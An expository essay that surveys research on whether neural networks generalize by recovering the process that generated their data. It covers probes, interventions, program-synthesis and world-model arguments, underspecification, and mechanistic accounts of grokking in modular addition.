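# Do neural networks generalize by recovering the process that generated their data?

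## What it means to recover the process behind the data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. The network then usually gives right answers on new examples of the same kind, and sometimes on inputs very different from any in its training set. One explanation for its success on unfamiliar inputs is that training has rebuilt inside the network the process that produced the examples, such as an arithmetic rule, the rules of a game, or a law of motion. This explanation is easiest to check when people already know the true process and can compare it with what the network computes.

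The data-generating process is the rule, mechanism or source that produced the training examples. For a list of sums it is just addition, but for images of handwritten digits it includes people, pens and cameras, and nobody could write it down in full. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) formalizes the idea by treating the observed data as the product of hidden variables. Understanding the process then means approximately reversing it to recover the hidden variables from the data.

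### New samples and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually keep some examples out of training and test the network on them. Good answers on this held-out data rule out pure memorization, but the data still comes from the same source as the training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents test how well it generalizes in distribution, while requests from ordinary users, which are more colloquial and have longer or shorter sentences, test how well it generalizes out of distribution. Arjovsky counts any statistical difference from the training data as out-of-distribution. A narrower usage, which suits cases with a known rule, reserves the term for test inputs from a range or kind that training did not cover.

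A test can differ from training in several ways. Suppose a network learns the sum 1 + 2 + ... + n from examples with n up to 100. A test with n = 150 goes beyond that range, and if the network reads the terms one at a time, the input is also longer than any in training. If the network instead learns sums from m to n, a test can combine two endpoints that were each common in training but never occurred together. Researchers can also test the network on a new task by briefly retraining it to report the average of the terms instead of the sum.

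Many of the networks discussed here are transformers, the type behind most language models. A transformer predicts the next item of a sequence from the earlier ones, and the items can be words, moves in a game or positions of a planet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as a running sum. The transformer turns each item into a list of numbers. In every layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing lists, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The transformer uses the final list to compute a probability for each possible next item. Training lowers the prediction error but doesn't directly constrain how the transformer computes its predictions.

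This is why held-out accuracy cannot settle the matter. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network to compute sin(x) for x between −π and π. On that interval a certain polynomial of degree nine stays within about 1.1% of the sine; further out the two curves part completely. The network's error was 0.3% inside the interval and 155.9% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as its inputs, in place of x, had an error of 0.3% in both regions. (That success was largely built in. The two input values repeat every 2π, so the test points landed on values the network had already met.)

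The sine data contained no noise, so in principle it did determine the function. Noisy data may not. Suppose two candidate processes differ by a typical amount ε on the training range, and there are n examples with noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on those examples can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of choosing the right process, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 examples, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, this limit is about 60%, not much better than a coin toss. In practice, the learner chooses according to its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data.

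### Three ways to match a process

A program can compute 1 + 2 + ... + n by adding the terms in a loop, by using the formula n(n+1)/2, or by looking up the answer in a table that stops at n = 100. All three methods give 5,050 for n = 100. For n = 101, the loop and the formula give 5,151, but the table has no entry.

Suppose the loop produced the data. The formula matches it in the weakest sense, *same outputs*, because it gives the same answer for every n. A stricter match, *same state*, requires equal internal variables. The formula fails this test because the loop passes through the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, which the formula never computes. Another program could keep the same running totals as the loop but compute them differently. At each step i from the second on, it would multiply the previous total by (i+1)/(i−1), going from 1 to 3, then 6, then 10. Only a program that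 adds the terms in the loop's order meets the strictest standard, *same steps*.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) makes the same distinction formally. A task is a function from inputs to outputs. An algorithm for the task is a graph whose inner nodes hold intermediate values, each depending on the nodes before it, and one task can have many algorithms. If the examples contain only n and the final sum, the loop and the formula produce identical data, so nothing in the data favours one over the other. A preference for the true steps would have to come from the network's inductive bias.

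The middle standard is close to what researchers mean by a world model. A network with a world model internally represents the state of the process behind the data and uses that representation to produce its outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Let w be the true situation, α(w) the input that an observer records from it, and f₁ the first part of the network. The network contains a world model if some simple function g can compute φ(w), a simplified description of w, from the network's internal activity, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w). Perfect answers are not enough to meet this definition. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. Because tic-tac-toe is finite, the table can be complete, so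 no input falls outside it as n = 101 did in the earlier example. Their definition covers only the state, not how a network would compute the effect of a move.

### Kinds of evidence

The easiest test is to change the inputs and look at the answers. This immediately exposes the table but can never distinguish the loop from the formula. As Barez and colleagues stress, two networks with identical outputs may work very differently inside, and one of them may depend on brittle shortcuts. A test also covers only finitely many inputs, so a network can pass it with a collection of heuristics, which are local rules that work on part of the inputs and do not derive from the general process. Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it, but it is not conclusive. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note that people who have mastered a rule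 still slip when memory or attention runs short, and they think language models may deserve the same allowance. For example, a correct loop on a machine that stores only four digits goes wrong at n = 141, where the total first exceeds 9,999.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as a running total, from a network's internal activity. If a simple probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may never use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might decode the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents the word. A powerful probe may also work out the quantity itself. For example, if it can read n, it could compute n(n+1)/2 even if the network never did. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the concern that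 complex probes infer features the network does not use. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, and as a control they often train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real quantity. Li and colleagues also want to check whether an equally simple function can read the state straight from the input, in which case the network did not have to learn it, and whether the output already contains the state, in which case the task nearly forced the network to represent it. A failed probe is weak evidence that the quantity is absent, since it may be there in a form that this probe cannot read.

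Researchers test whether the network uses a quantity by intervening, which means editing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as expected. If the loop runs for n = 5 and its running total is changed from 6 to 10 after the third step, it adds 4 and 5 and ends at 19 instead of 15. The multiplying program, after the same edit, ends at 25. A well-chosen edit can therefore distinguish two programs that a probe could not. Li and colleagues cite an early case from a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When the experimenters fixed the neuron's value at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. Another method copies activity between runs. If copying a component's activity from a run on "The capital of France is" into a run on the same prompt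 about Germany changes the answer from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer.

Interventions can mislead researchers whether or not they have the predicted effect. If an edit has no effect, the network may simply have used a second copy of the information. If an edit has the predicted effect, that result depends on how the researcher maps the network's activity onto the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. On a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, their maps achieved perfect scores even for language models with random weights. Linear maps avoid this problem, but they assume that networks store information linearly, which some networks do not always do.

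The most ambitious approach is to read the algorithm off the network's weights and activity. Barez and colleagues recount a case where this worked well, in a small two-layer transformer that continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, the right continuation is C. One attention component records at each position the item before it, so C's position holds a record of B. A second component, at the final B, finds the position with that record and raises the probability of C. Experimenters can test this account of the steps by disabling the components. Accounts of larger networks are less complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that the part of a network researchers isolate typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

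Even a complete account of how a network computes may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also tested two different algorithms as descriptions of the whole network, and both passed every intervention. XOR is a tiny task that leaves a network with a lot of spare capacity, and the number of readings fell when they trained networks on up to four such tasks at once. But none of the networks in their main experiments had only one reading. Finding one algorithm that fits a network is therefore not enough to show that the network follows the same steps as the process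 that generated its data.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures a network's inductive bias by fine-tuning it, which means training an already trained network further on a new and usually smaller dataset. In the simplest version, each state of the supposed process gets a random label, 0 or 1. The network is fine-tuned on a few labelled inputs and then predicts labels for others, and this is repeated with many random labellings. The network should give the same label to two orders of moves that lead to the same tic-tac-toe position, and should often give different labels to inputs in different states. Both conditions matter, since a network that always answered 0 would meet the first perfectly. The method addresses a weakness of ordinary probes, which cannot show which of several readable states a network relies on. But fine-tuning changes the network,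 so a poor score shows only that the network did not build on the state when it learned the new task. It might still have used that state in the old one.

Finally, symbolic regression searches automatically for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Vafa and colleagues applied it to the forces that a network trained on orbits predicted for planets, and got formulas with no resemblance to Newton's law. Such a formula is easy to read and gives definite information about the network's outputs, but none about how the network computes them. Given the numbers 1, 3, 6 and 10, the search would return n(n+1)/2 whichever program had produced them. A close fit also doesn't guarantee the right formula. In the sine experiment, a related method that had only x to work with reached 0.0% error on the training range and more than 9,999% outside it.

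### The question

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) claims that a model generalizes out of distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the data-generating mechanism. A related view describes deep learning as a search for programs. Whether the paper's claim holds depends on how "equivalent" is defined. In the small example, the formula is right for every n, though it uses neither the loop's running totals nor its additions. If the definition is strict enough to exclude the formula, the claim is false.

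When a network succeeds out of distribution, any of the three matches might explain it. The network may follow the same steps as the true process. It may keep the same state but update it in some other way. Or it may match only the outputs, using either a different general rule, like the formula, or heuristics that happen to work on the test inputs. The explanation may vary across a network's inputs. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with heuristics, and they cite a network trained on the board game Othello that appears to do so.

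## Arguments that generalization requires the true process

Several general arguments link success on unfamiliar inputs to recovering the true process, without relying on an inspection of any particular network. Some concern what training tends to find, while others are meant to show what a model must contain if it already succeeds on such inputs.

### Short programs

Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of observations. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with all of them, giving shorter programs more weight. In the standard version, a program of L bits starts with weight 2^−L and keeps it as long as its output matches the data. A lookup table for 1 + 2 + ... + n grows with every new n, while the formula n(n+1)/2 stays the same length, so the formula soon outweighs the table.

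This method, known as Solomonoff induction, has a limited total prediction error if a program generates the data. Suppose a program of 50 bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The weighted mixture then gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−50. If the error of each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the next symbol, the errors over the whole sequence add up to at most 50 bits, so nearly all the predictions must be good. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay that applies these ideas to neural networks, gives the general form of this bound. It also warns that a more familiar argument for the method is circular, because it assumes that the data came from a short program.

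The guarantee applies to the predictions, not to finding the program that produced the data. The loop and the formula fit the same sums, so the shorter one keeps more of the weight, regardless of which produced them.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time. The essay's hypothesis is that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, achieves a similar result by tending to find compact programs made of simple parts, each working on only a few inputs. Some networks do contain such parts. The essay describes how Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a dog-head detector that takes input from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The same edge detectors help recognize wheels, faces and buildings. A small network trained on modular addition also learns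 a compact general method.

The essay also cites as support an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier once on real labels and once on random ones. It fitted the training examples almost perfectly both times, but generalized only from the real labels. On the essay's hypothesis, a short program can fit the real labels, while only something like a lookup table can fit the random ones. The experiment shows that the network's capacity alone cannot explain why it generalizes. But any inductive bias that suits photographs would give the same result, whether or not it favours short programs.

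The essay acknowledges gaps in its argument. First, it is unclear what it means for a network to contain a program. Changing one operation in a program can change its whole behaviour, but a network's weights vary continuously. If someone gradually changed the weights of a memorizing network into those of a network that computes a rule, the outputs would change smoothly, with no obvious point at which one program replaced the other. Second, no one knows how small local steps could favour short programs, or find them so much faster than Solomonoff's method does.

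Ordinary training cannot learn some functions that short programs can compute. A pseudorandom function can have a short program, but if the cryptography behind it is sound, no fast procedure can distinguish its outputs from random ones. Ordinary training is a fast procedure, so it cannot learn the function, although Solomonoff's method would need little data to do so. Another example is parity, which is whether an odd number of k particular bits in an n-bit input are 1. One of the essay's readers estimates that training takes close to n^k steps. For n = 100, that is about 10,000 steps when k = 2 and 10²⁰ when k = 10, though the program is hardly any longer. So if training prefers simple rules, simplicity cannot mean program length alone.

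### Exact and approximate rules

*Exactness at Inference* argues that, whatever kind of solution training tends to produce, an approximation fitted to data has no reason to stay correct outside the region where it was fitted. For example, the straight line through the curve y = x² at x = 3 and x = 4 is y = 7x − 12. The gap between the curve and the line is (x − 3)(x − 4). Between the two points, the line differs from the curve by at most 0.25, but at x = 10 it gives 58 and the true value is 100. Using a shorter segment hardly helps. The line through the curve at x = 3.99 and x = 4 stays within 0.000025 of it between those points, but still gives only 63.94 at x = 10.

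Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs therefore computes straight segments joined at breakpoints, and the last segment continues beyond the data. More data mainly improves the position of the breakpoints. In one of the paper's experiments on x², going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. Networks that use the GELU, a smoother unit common in transformers, also become nearly straight far from the data. A small GELU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

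The paper's most persuasive evidence is that a ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x| over an interval around zero extrapolates it with essentially no error. The function consists of two straight pieces, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. These networks can therefore extrapolate, but they fail when the true function lies outside the set of functions they can compute exactly. They also fail when the data don't determine which function in that set is the right one. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if it trains on three of them it won't produce the other 47.

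The paper bases its criterion of structural equivalence between model and generating mechanism on such cases. The two are equivalent if the parts and operations of one map onto those of the other in a way that preserves every relation, for all admissible inputs. Ordinary computer arithmetic for x² qualifies, apart from rounding. The paper also insists that the function must be exact, whatever computes it. On that reading, n(n+1)/2 should count as equivalent to the loop, and the criterion requires only the same outputs. It is then close to the truism that a model is right everywhere only if it computes the right function.

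Useful generalization doesn't have to be exact, either. When Aguilar and colleagues gave a network sin x and cos x as inputs, it extrapolated well with a fitted approximation. The paper accounts for similar cases by separating the exact part of a model from the fitted part. In the sine example, people supplied the exact part, which was the conversion of x to sin x and cos x.

Small errors matter more when a model feeds its outputs back into itself. If each of 20 stages doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001 of its own, the final error can reach about 105. An exact rule has no error to pass on, so it has an advantage in long calculations.

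### Theorems about agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more precise claim about agents that make decisions. The agent's environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which affect the payoff of a decision. Someone changes the environment, for example by forcing a variable to a fixed value, and tells the agent what has changed. The theorem assumes that the agent then decides optimally for every such change and every random mixture of changes. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that influence the payoff and that the best decision depends on the environment. Under these conditions, anyone who knows the payoffs can use the agent's decisions alone to work out the causal links and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff, except in finely tuned environments that together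 have probability zero.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent must decide whether to take an umbrella without seeing the weather. Compared with leaving it at home, taking it is worth 3 points more if it rains and 1 point less if it stays dry. The chance of rain under a cloudy sky is unknown and is written r. If an experimenter forces the sky to be cloudy, the umbrella's expected advantage is 3r − (1 − r), or 4r − 1. If the experimenter instead forces clouds with probability q and dry weather otherwise, the advantage becomes q(4r − 1) − (1 − q) = 4qr − 1, so an optimal agent changes its decision at q = 1/(4r). If the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.5, r must be 0.5.

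A similar series of questions about a forced clear sky might give a 0.1 chance of rain. Forcing the clouds then changes the chance of rain, so clouds must be a cause of rain. If the agent's decisions imply a 0.3 chance of rain when nobody interferes, the sky must be cloudy half the time. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Weak causal links may then go undetected.

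*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that take many actions to pursue many goals. Its "world model" is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, whereas Li and colleagues' definition covers only the current state. The paper assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, that it has fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

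Suppose that pushing a closed door opens it with unknown probability p. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways: by making n separate attempts of which at most r succeed, or by making n attempts of which more than r succeed. Its actions reveal which of the two it is pursuing. As r rises from 0 to n, a capable agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of successes. If n = 100 and the switch comes at r = 30, p is about 0.3. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

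√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.3 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that achieves half the best possible success rate. It shrinks as the goals get longer.

The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach its goals on the next step, even optimal behaviour gives no useful information about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. The method may still work where the theorem's assumptions fail. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

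*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites this theorem as proof that general agents need world models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially visible environments. But Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, determines the probabilities. The person asking the questions, not the agent, does the calculation that extracts them. In the same way, anyone can extract the numbers that the loop adds from the formula n(n+1)/2. Subtracting its value for n = 99 from its value for n = 100 gives 5,050 − 4,950 = 100, the last number that the loop adds, although the formula never adds it.

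A large enough table of correct actions would also satisfy the 2025 theorem. Richens and colleagues write that they prove the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use" in, for instance, planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also allows that a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. In this sense, the theorems connect broad competence with information about the true process, but they do not establish whether the network represents the state in a form that a simple probe could read, or whether it follows the same steps as the environment.

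### Recovering hidden variables

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, for one kind of data, a perfectly trained classifier recovers the hidden variables. Each example starts as a point z on a sphere, whose coordinates are the hidden variables. The points in each class cluster around a centre on the sphere in a bell-shaped pattern. A generator turns z into an observed input x, such as an image, and never turns two different points into the same input. The network turns x into an internal list of numbers f(x), and its last layer uses weighted sums of that list to assign probabilities to the classes.

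The result follows from comparing two expressions. For equally common classes with centres v₁ and v₂, the logarithm of the true odds between them is κ(v₁ − v₂)·z, where κ measures how tightly the points cluster. The network's log odds have the form (w₁ − w₂)·f(x), where w₁ and w₂ are weights in its last layer. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, penalizes low probabilities for the right class and reaches its minimum only when the two expressions agree for every pair of classes. If enough classes have centres in different directions, f(x) must then be a linear function of z. A version of the theorem holds even when every training example has its own label, so the labels need not be meaningful.

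In simulations with five hidden variables and 100 classes, a linear readout of f(x) explained 99.8% of the variation in the true variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 variables, and to 65.5% with five variables and very tight clusters. Reizinger and colleagues also tested networks on artificial images with known properties. In one dataset, the correlation between true and decoded object size was 0.21 when decoded from the raw pixels and 0.99 when decoded from a trained network. In another, the raw pixels already gave 0.92 for horizontal position, so the network's 0.99 is much less impressive.

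Of these arguments, this one gives the best general reason to expect a match in state, because it derives the match from the training objective without assuming broad success. It still requires data of the right form and training that reaches the true minimum. The match holds only up to a linear map, so the network may mix the hidden variables together. The theorem does not cover the steps by which the generator made the image, or images that the generator could never have made.

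### Many rules for the same data

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner that makes no assumptions can do no better than chance on inputs it has not seen. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the learner sees six of them. The labels of the other two can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two right on average across these four cases. To do better, it needs something besides the data that favours the true rule. The theorem does not rule out learning in practice, because it weights all four cases equally and real processes rarely make them equally likely.

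Arbitrary details of training often determine which of several equally accurate models it produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Similarly, x² and x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) agree at x = 1, 2 and 3, but give 100 and 604 at x = 10. D'Amour and colleagues studied systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied choices as arbitrary as the random seed, which sets, among other things, a network's initial weights. In every application they examined, the resulting models matched on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, such as altered images or particular groups of patients.

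They distinguish underspecification from cases where a network does better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in that data, so identically trained networks should all have learned to use them. When training is underspecified, a network with the right rule would score about the same as the others on held-out data, so those scores could not identify it.

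Even unlimited data of the same kind may not be enough to identify cause and effect. Richens and Everitt point out that the joint statistics of two variables generally fit either causal direction. For example, complete records of clouds and rain would not by themselves show which causes the other, yet an agent needs to know this if someone is going to manipulate the clouds. Their theorem therefore also implies that an agent cannot learn to adapt to all such changes unless its training data or inductive bias determines the causal direction.

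The effect of random seeds is some evidence against a strong version of the program-synthesis hypothesis, because the seed should make little difference if training reliably finds the simplest rule that fits. *Deep learning as program synthesis* cites opposing evidence that networks with different seeds, and even different architectures, often develop internal representations that a linear map can convert into one another. Both findings can be true, since networks may share most of their representations but use them differently on inputs that training rarely or never covered.

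## Modular addition and ordinary addition

Addition modulo 113 works like a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. A sum of 113 or more wraps around, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 130 − 113 = 17. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Small networks learn this table well from a fraction of its entries, and several groups have worked out from the trained weights how the networks compute the sums. Few other cases allow such a close comparison between a network's method and the process that generated its data.

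### A late jump in accuracy

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table of this kind and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. In their most striking run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It answered almost all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and neared perfect accuracy only after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

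The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects and the network was trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out entries rose more or less together. On some tables, the networks did not generalize at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized, even with 95% of the entries. That formula is hardly longer than the ones they learned, so this is another case where training fails to find a short program.

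### Adding by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using a random 30% of the possible input pairs. The model memorized these pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The researchers then worked out the algorithm it had learned.

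The network begins by placing each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so each increase of 1 moves it k/113 of a turn. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For k = 14, the number 50 makes 700/113 turns, which is six full turns plus 70.1°. The number 80 sits at 328.1°. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, roughly (0.34, 0.94) for 50 and (0.85, −0.53) for 80.

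It then adds the angles, using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

In the example, the cosine is 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 ≈ 0.79 and the sine is 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 ≈ 0.62. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2°, the position of 17 on this circle.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c = 17. One frequency alone would leave the answer in doubt, because 25 sits only 3.2° from 17 on the first circle. The other circles put 25 elsewhere. With equal weights, some of the scores for 50 + 80 are:

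| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The closest competitors are 33 and 1, which tie at 2.59. The neighbouring number 18 does much worse.

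Strong evidence supports this account. The network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to its input symbols, consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Sums of the cosines above explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which delete part of a network's activity. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly increased the loss, the measure of prediction error. Deleting everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the deleted part was mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would score by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

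The obvious program for making the table adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The rotation method never subtracts 113, and it doesn't represent 130 and 17 differently, since both fall on the same point of every circle. It therefore produces the same outputs as the program, but its state and steps are different.

However, someone could have made the same table by turning a real dial, for example by 50 clicks and then by 80, and reading off the position. The network's angles would track that dial's position quite well. The 12,769 entries don't show which process produced them, so whether the network matches the state of that process depends on the table's history, which the network could not have learned.

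### Rival accounts

Later researchers mostly accept the circles but disagree about how the network combines them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the *clock*. It has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. They also trained a constant-attention variant on addition modulo 59 and found that it used a different method, the *pizza*, which averages the two points. In the earlier example with k = 14, the points lie at 70.1° and −31.9°, and their midpoint lies at 19.1°, half the sum of the two angles (38.2°). The direction of the midpoint therefore also identifies the answer.

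However, the midpoint lies inside the circle, here at 0.63 of the radius, and the score shrinks accordingly. If the two points are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums differ. The pizza's score for the right answer should therefore depend on the difference between a and b, while the clock's should not.

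The constant-attention network showed this dependence. When Zhong and colleagues isolated its circles one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because points that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They examined the values entering the hidden neurons in one network of each kind that Zhong's group had published. In both networks these values formed the flat disc expected of a pizza, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their finding revises the middle step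 of Nanda's account but keeps the circles and the final cosines. Many ablations had already supported the clock explanation, so claims that a network follows particular steps call for caution.

The methods also extend beyond addition. A small matrix can express a rotation, and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. Other operations, such as combining permutations, have their own sets of matrices, called representations, whose products mirror the operation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks learn a few representations and multiply the matrices, with the circles as a special case. In a network trained on the 120 permutations of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Networks with different random seeds learned different representations.

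Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions but found circuits based on cosets instead, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). A coset is a class of related elements, such as all the permutations that move the first object to third place. Several cosets may have only one permutation in common, so a network can find the answer by elimination without multiplying matrices.

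McCracken and colleagues try to unite these accounts using the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine any number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves the remainders 3 and 10. The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split into factors this way, but circles provide a rough substitute. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 are neighbours, and a neuron that responds to that part of the circle groups them into a class. Another frequency puts 17 in a class with different numbers, and after a few frequencies only 17 belongs to all the classes. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to make the correct answer stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks of several designs followed this pattern.

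They deliberately leave open how a network computes each class. Their account can therefore cover both the clock and the pizza, but it doesn't show which steps a given network follows.

Earlier studies had found no clear pattern in networks trained on modular multiplication, and the networks seemed to use all frequencies at once. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026), Nguyen found a pattern by reordering the numbers. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 pass through every number from 1 to 112 before they repeat. The exponent that gives a number is its discrete logarithm. For example, 3⁵ gives 17, 3⁷ gives 40 and 3¹² gives 2. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 17 × 40 gives 3¹², or 2. (Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 680 is 6 × 113 + 2.) With the numbers in order of their exponents, Nguyen found only four important frequencies, and 496 of the 512 hidden neurons responded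 almost entirely to one frequency each. The same mechanism appeared with about 80% of the random seeds.

A network can use discrete logarithms without calculating any. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, because the inputs are arbitrary symbols, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Nguyen's network therefore had no way to distinguish the two tasks from its training data, although the program that generated the data used multiplication.

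### Why the network stops memorizing

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to follow the rotation method through training. They measured the network's performance with only those frequencies in its output, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized without using the frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the rotation method gradually took over on the training pairs, but the loss on held-out pairs stayed high until the final phase, which lasted to about epoch 14,000. In that phase, the network lost its memorized answers, the held-out loss fell suddenly, and accuracy jumped.

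Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With their settings, weights shrank by 0.1% per step, enough to halve an unused weight in about 700 steps. A weight keeps its size only if it helps to reduce the loss. Memorizing each additional pair requires more weight, while the rotation method needs about the same amount for any number of pairs. With enough data, rotation therefore gives equally good answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. This explanation fits Power's findings that smaller training sets meant longer delays and that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other adjustments to training.

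*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests the idea by comparing tasks. In arithmetic modulo 97, the memorizing solution had a weight measure of about 9,600 for multiplication and 3,900 for addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long for multiplication. On a version of the parity task, the memorizing solution had smaller weights than the final one, and no grokking occurred, as the theory predicts.

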